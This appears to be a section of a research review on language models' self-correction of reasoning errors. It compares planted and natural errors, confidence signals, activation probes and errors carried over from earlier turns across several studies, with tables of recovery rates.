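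### Wrong answers in unaltered traces

In the four reasoning models that Phan and colleagues tested, at most 1.9% of ordinary runs had a wrong trace followed by a right answer. This is a share of all runs, and most traces were right and left nothing to recover from, so it is not a recovery rate. The table gives percentages of all runs, then the share of wrong traces that led to a right answer, calculated from those percentages.

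| Reasoning model | GSM8K: wrong trace | Wrong trace, right answer | Share of wrong traces | MATH-500: wrong trace | Wrong trace, right answer | Share of wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.5 | 1.9 | 10.9 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7.3 | 0.5 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5.5 | 0.5 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 7.7 |

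The MATH-500 shares are very rough, since 0.2% of 500 problems is one problem. Even so, the contrast with planted errors is large. On GSM8K, the R1 distills gave a right answer after a wrong trace in more than half of all runs with a planted error.

Phan and colleagues conclude that natural errors do not trigger the models' ability to criticize their own reasoning. But the experimenters planted errors in problems that the models usually solve, so a fresh attempt in the answer section would often succeed. Natural errors usually occur on problems that the model finds difficult, where a fresh attempt is more likely to fail. The same contrast between planted and natural errors would therefore appear if the models silently solved the problem again instead of criticizing their reasoning.

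Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked for wrong answers earlier in the trace. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and had a language model mark each place where a trace reached a possible answer. They called the text between one possible answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

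The 2% is also easy to misread because many reflections follow an answer that is already right. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points between the first answer and the last. If the first answer were right 70% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points would mean a net correction of about 12% of the wrong answers. Between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens came after the first answer, a large share for such a small gain in accuracy.

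Jiang and colleagues compared the first full solution in a trace with the later ones, using five reasoning models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. Their figures imply that when the first solution was wrong, later ones stayed wrong 92% to 99% of the time. They report this rate as 75.4% to 82.8%, but those percentages also count cases where the first solution was right and a later one wrong.

They also found that later solutions turned a right answer into a wrong one more often than they corrected a wrong one, whereas Kang and colleagues found a small net gain. The two teams divide traces differently, which may explain the disagreement. Both found that models rarely correct a wrong answer once they have reached it.

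These low rates do not directly contradict the near-perfect recovery that von Recum and colleagues found after one planted step. The closest natural equivalent of that recovery is a repair made before the model's first answer, and none of these three studies of unaltered traces counts such repairs. For example, if a model writes a wrong sum and fixes it two lines later, its first answer will be right, and neither Kang's team nor Jiang's will count a correction.

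Reasoning models can fix many natural errors when prompted to. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts that identified errors from early in Qwen3-8B's trace. When prompted during its first solution, the model corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. In most of the others, it changed the wording but kept reasoning from the error. The share of genuine corrections fell to about 5% once the model had moved on to later solutions.

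*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports a similar result for 62 wrong answers that R1 or QwQ had failed to correct. The researchers cut each trace after the first wrong answer and asked the model to reflect more fully, including on what caused the failure and how to change strategy. The models then corrected 43 of the 62. Another attempt without the special prompt might also have fixed some of them, but missing knowledge doesn't explain every uncorrected error.

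### Do models show doubt when they make an error?

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, examined natural errors step by step in four non-reasoning models. After each step of a mathematics problem, the model stated its confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then marked the first wrong step. Theron kept only problems that the model solved between 15% and 85% of the time, so that it was able to solve each one.

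This left 2,017 solutions with an error, of which 231 (11%) still ended in the right answer. At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors.

Theron then cut solutions off after the first wrong step, set both confidence figures to either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. In another version, the text included "Wait, I think Step *k* contains an error", with *k* replaced by the number of the wrong step. Theron also tried the two confidence levels after correct steps. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

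| Non-reasoning model | Wrong step: 95% confidence | Wrong step: 10% confidence | Wrong step: "Wait…" | Sound step: 95% confidence | Sound step: 10% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 37.0 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

Added doubt helped every model after a real error and hurt every model after a sound step, a cost that Tsui's experiments with "Wait" could not show. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many of the steps that receive the low figure are actually wrong. The break-even share is

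break-even share = loss on sound steps ÷ (gain on wrong steps + loss on sound steps)

A monitor that flagged steps for doubt would have to be right more than 56% of the time to improve Llama's accuracy. This threshold is 13.0 ÷ (10.2 + 13.0).

Theron concludes that the bottleneck is detecting the error rather than repairing it. The results only partly support this, because at least 57% of continuations still failed even when the text identified the step containing the error.

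A model's activations might also reflect an error when its text expresses no doubt. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its solution was wrong. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model among the nine they tested, the probe scored a random wrong trace as more likely to be wrong than a random right one 85% of the time.

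The probe might just recognize hard problems, where errors are more common. To check this, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. The wrong traces scored higher in most of the non-reasoning models they checked, but not in the R1 distill, where only 14 problems had both right and wrong traces. The evidence that reasoning models have a hidden awareness of their natural errors is therefore weak.

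### The task and the type of error

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models with seven non-reasoning ones, all with between 3B and 9B parameters. GPT-4o read each response and marked failures such as invalid inferences, factual errors and skipped steps. Among responses with at least one failure, the recovery rate was the share that still reached the right answer.

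On MATH-500, the recovery rate was 40.8% for reasoning models and 17.8% for non-reasoning models. On MMLU-Pro, it was 16.8% and 6.3%. The order reversed on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, with 11.1% for reasoning models and 24.5% for the others. Non-reasoning models took more shortcuts on that test, and the shortcuts often worked. A shortcut that works counts as a recovery even though the model had no error to fix.

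One of the listed failures, the "lucky guess", is by definition a right answer with wrong reasoning, so every lucky guess raises the recovery rate. GPT-4o also saw the correct answer, which may have made it more likely to find failures in wrong responses. Comparing responses in which the model corrected itself with those in which it didn't is more informative than the rates themselves. Among responses with a failure, those with a self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often, although this is only a correlation.

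Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), three chat models, none run as a reasoning model, attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and then reviewed their wrong solutions. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate at 94%, corrected 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 29.1% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li proposes that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make more calculation slips. Such slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's.

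This would be a problem for planted-error tests because they mostly use changed numbers and operations, which would resemble a model's own errors less as models improved. But Li's evidence is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected 5, the confidence intervals for the three models overlap, and each model classified its own errors. Claude recognized only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected 29%, which suggests some of the corrections were simply new attempts.

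### Mistakes in earlier turns

A model's past errors can also cause new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the user named one word and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. They rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

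Without reasoning, models made more new errors when their history contained more old ones. Even large models (DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B) got worse as the share of errors rose, though they were nearly perfect after an error-free history. Qwen3 models with thinking on stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, reinforcement learning may make a model aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the text. Second, the thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers, and their earlier traces were no longer in the conversation. Neither reason requires the model to notice an error. The score also counts a turn as correct if the model adds the new number properly to a wrong total, so it measures whether the model avoids new errors, not whether it repairs old ones.

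Reasoning does not always stop a model from being misled by earlier wrong answers. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question repeatedly, with wrong answers in the model's earlier turns. Accuracy on 43 spatial reasoning problems fell for all three models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (which had a thinking budget of up to 2,048 tokens), by an average of 37%. A wrong answer is easier to copy here than in the running-total task, because the question stays the same.

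In these problems, the planted answer was usually the model's own most common mistake, which brings the test closer to natural errors. In multiple-choice tests of small open models, the researchers instead planted wrong options chosen at random, and the models copied those too. After two turns with planted answers, 87% of the wrong answers from Qwen3-4B's non-reasoning version repeated the planted option, and after ten turns 94% did. A model can therefore accept an error that it would be unlikely to make by itself.

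Nam and colleagues also added planted mistakes to reinforcement learning. This made small models much better at ignoring wrong answers in their history, but did not reliably help them improve over their own successive attempts.

### Which models the evidence covers

| Study | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural errors** | | |
| Tsui | None | Three, 7B to 8B |
| Phan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and three R1 distills | None |
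| Kang and colleagues | Eight, 7B to 685B, including R1-0528 and gpt-oss-20b | None in the trace analysis |
| Jiang and colleagues | Two Qwen3 models and three R1 distills in the main comparison | None |
| Theron | None | Four, 7B to 14.7B |
| Yuan and colleagues | One R1 distill | Eight, 1.5B to 72B |
| Nyandwi and colleagues | Eight, 3B to 9B | Seven, 3B to 9B |
| Li | None | DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku |
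| **Planted errors in earlier turns** | | |
| Sinha and colleagues | Qwen3 with thinking on | Qwen3 with thinking off, Gemma 3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Nam and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 and seven open models; Claude Sonnet 4.6's mode is not specified |

The evidence on natural errors in reasoning models comes almost entirely from open-weight models, many of them small distilled models. Most closed models do not allow prefilling, and the two that Tsui tested ran without reasoning. Outsiders can collect a closed model's wrong answers without prefilling, but if the trace is hidden, they cannot see which errors the model fixed before answering. Developers can read and alter their own models' full traces, so they are in the best position to run these tests on current frontier models.
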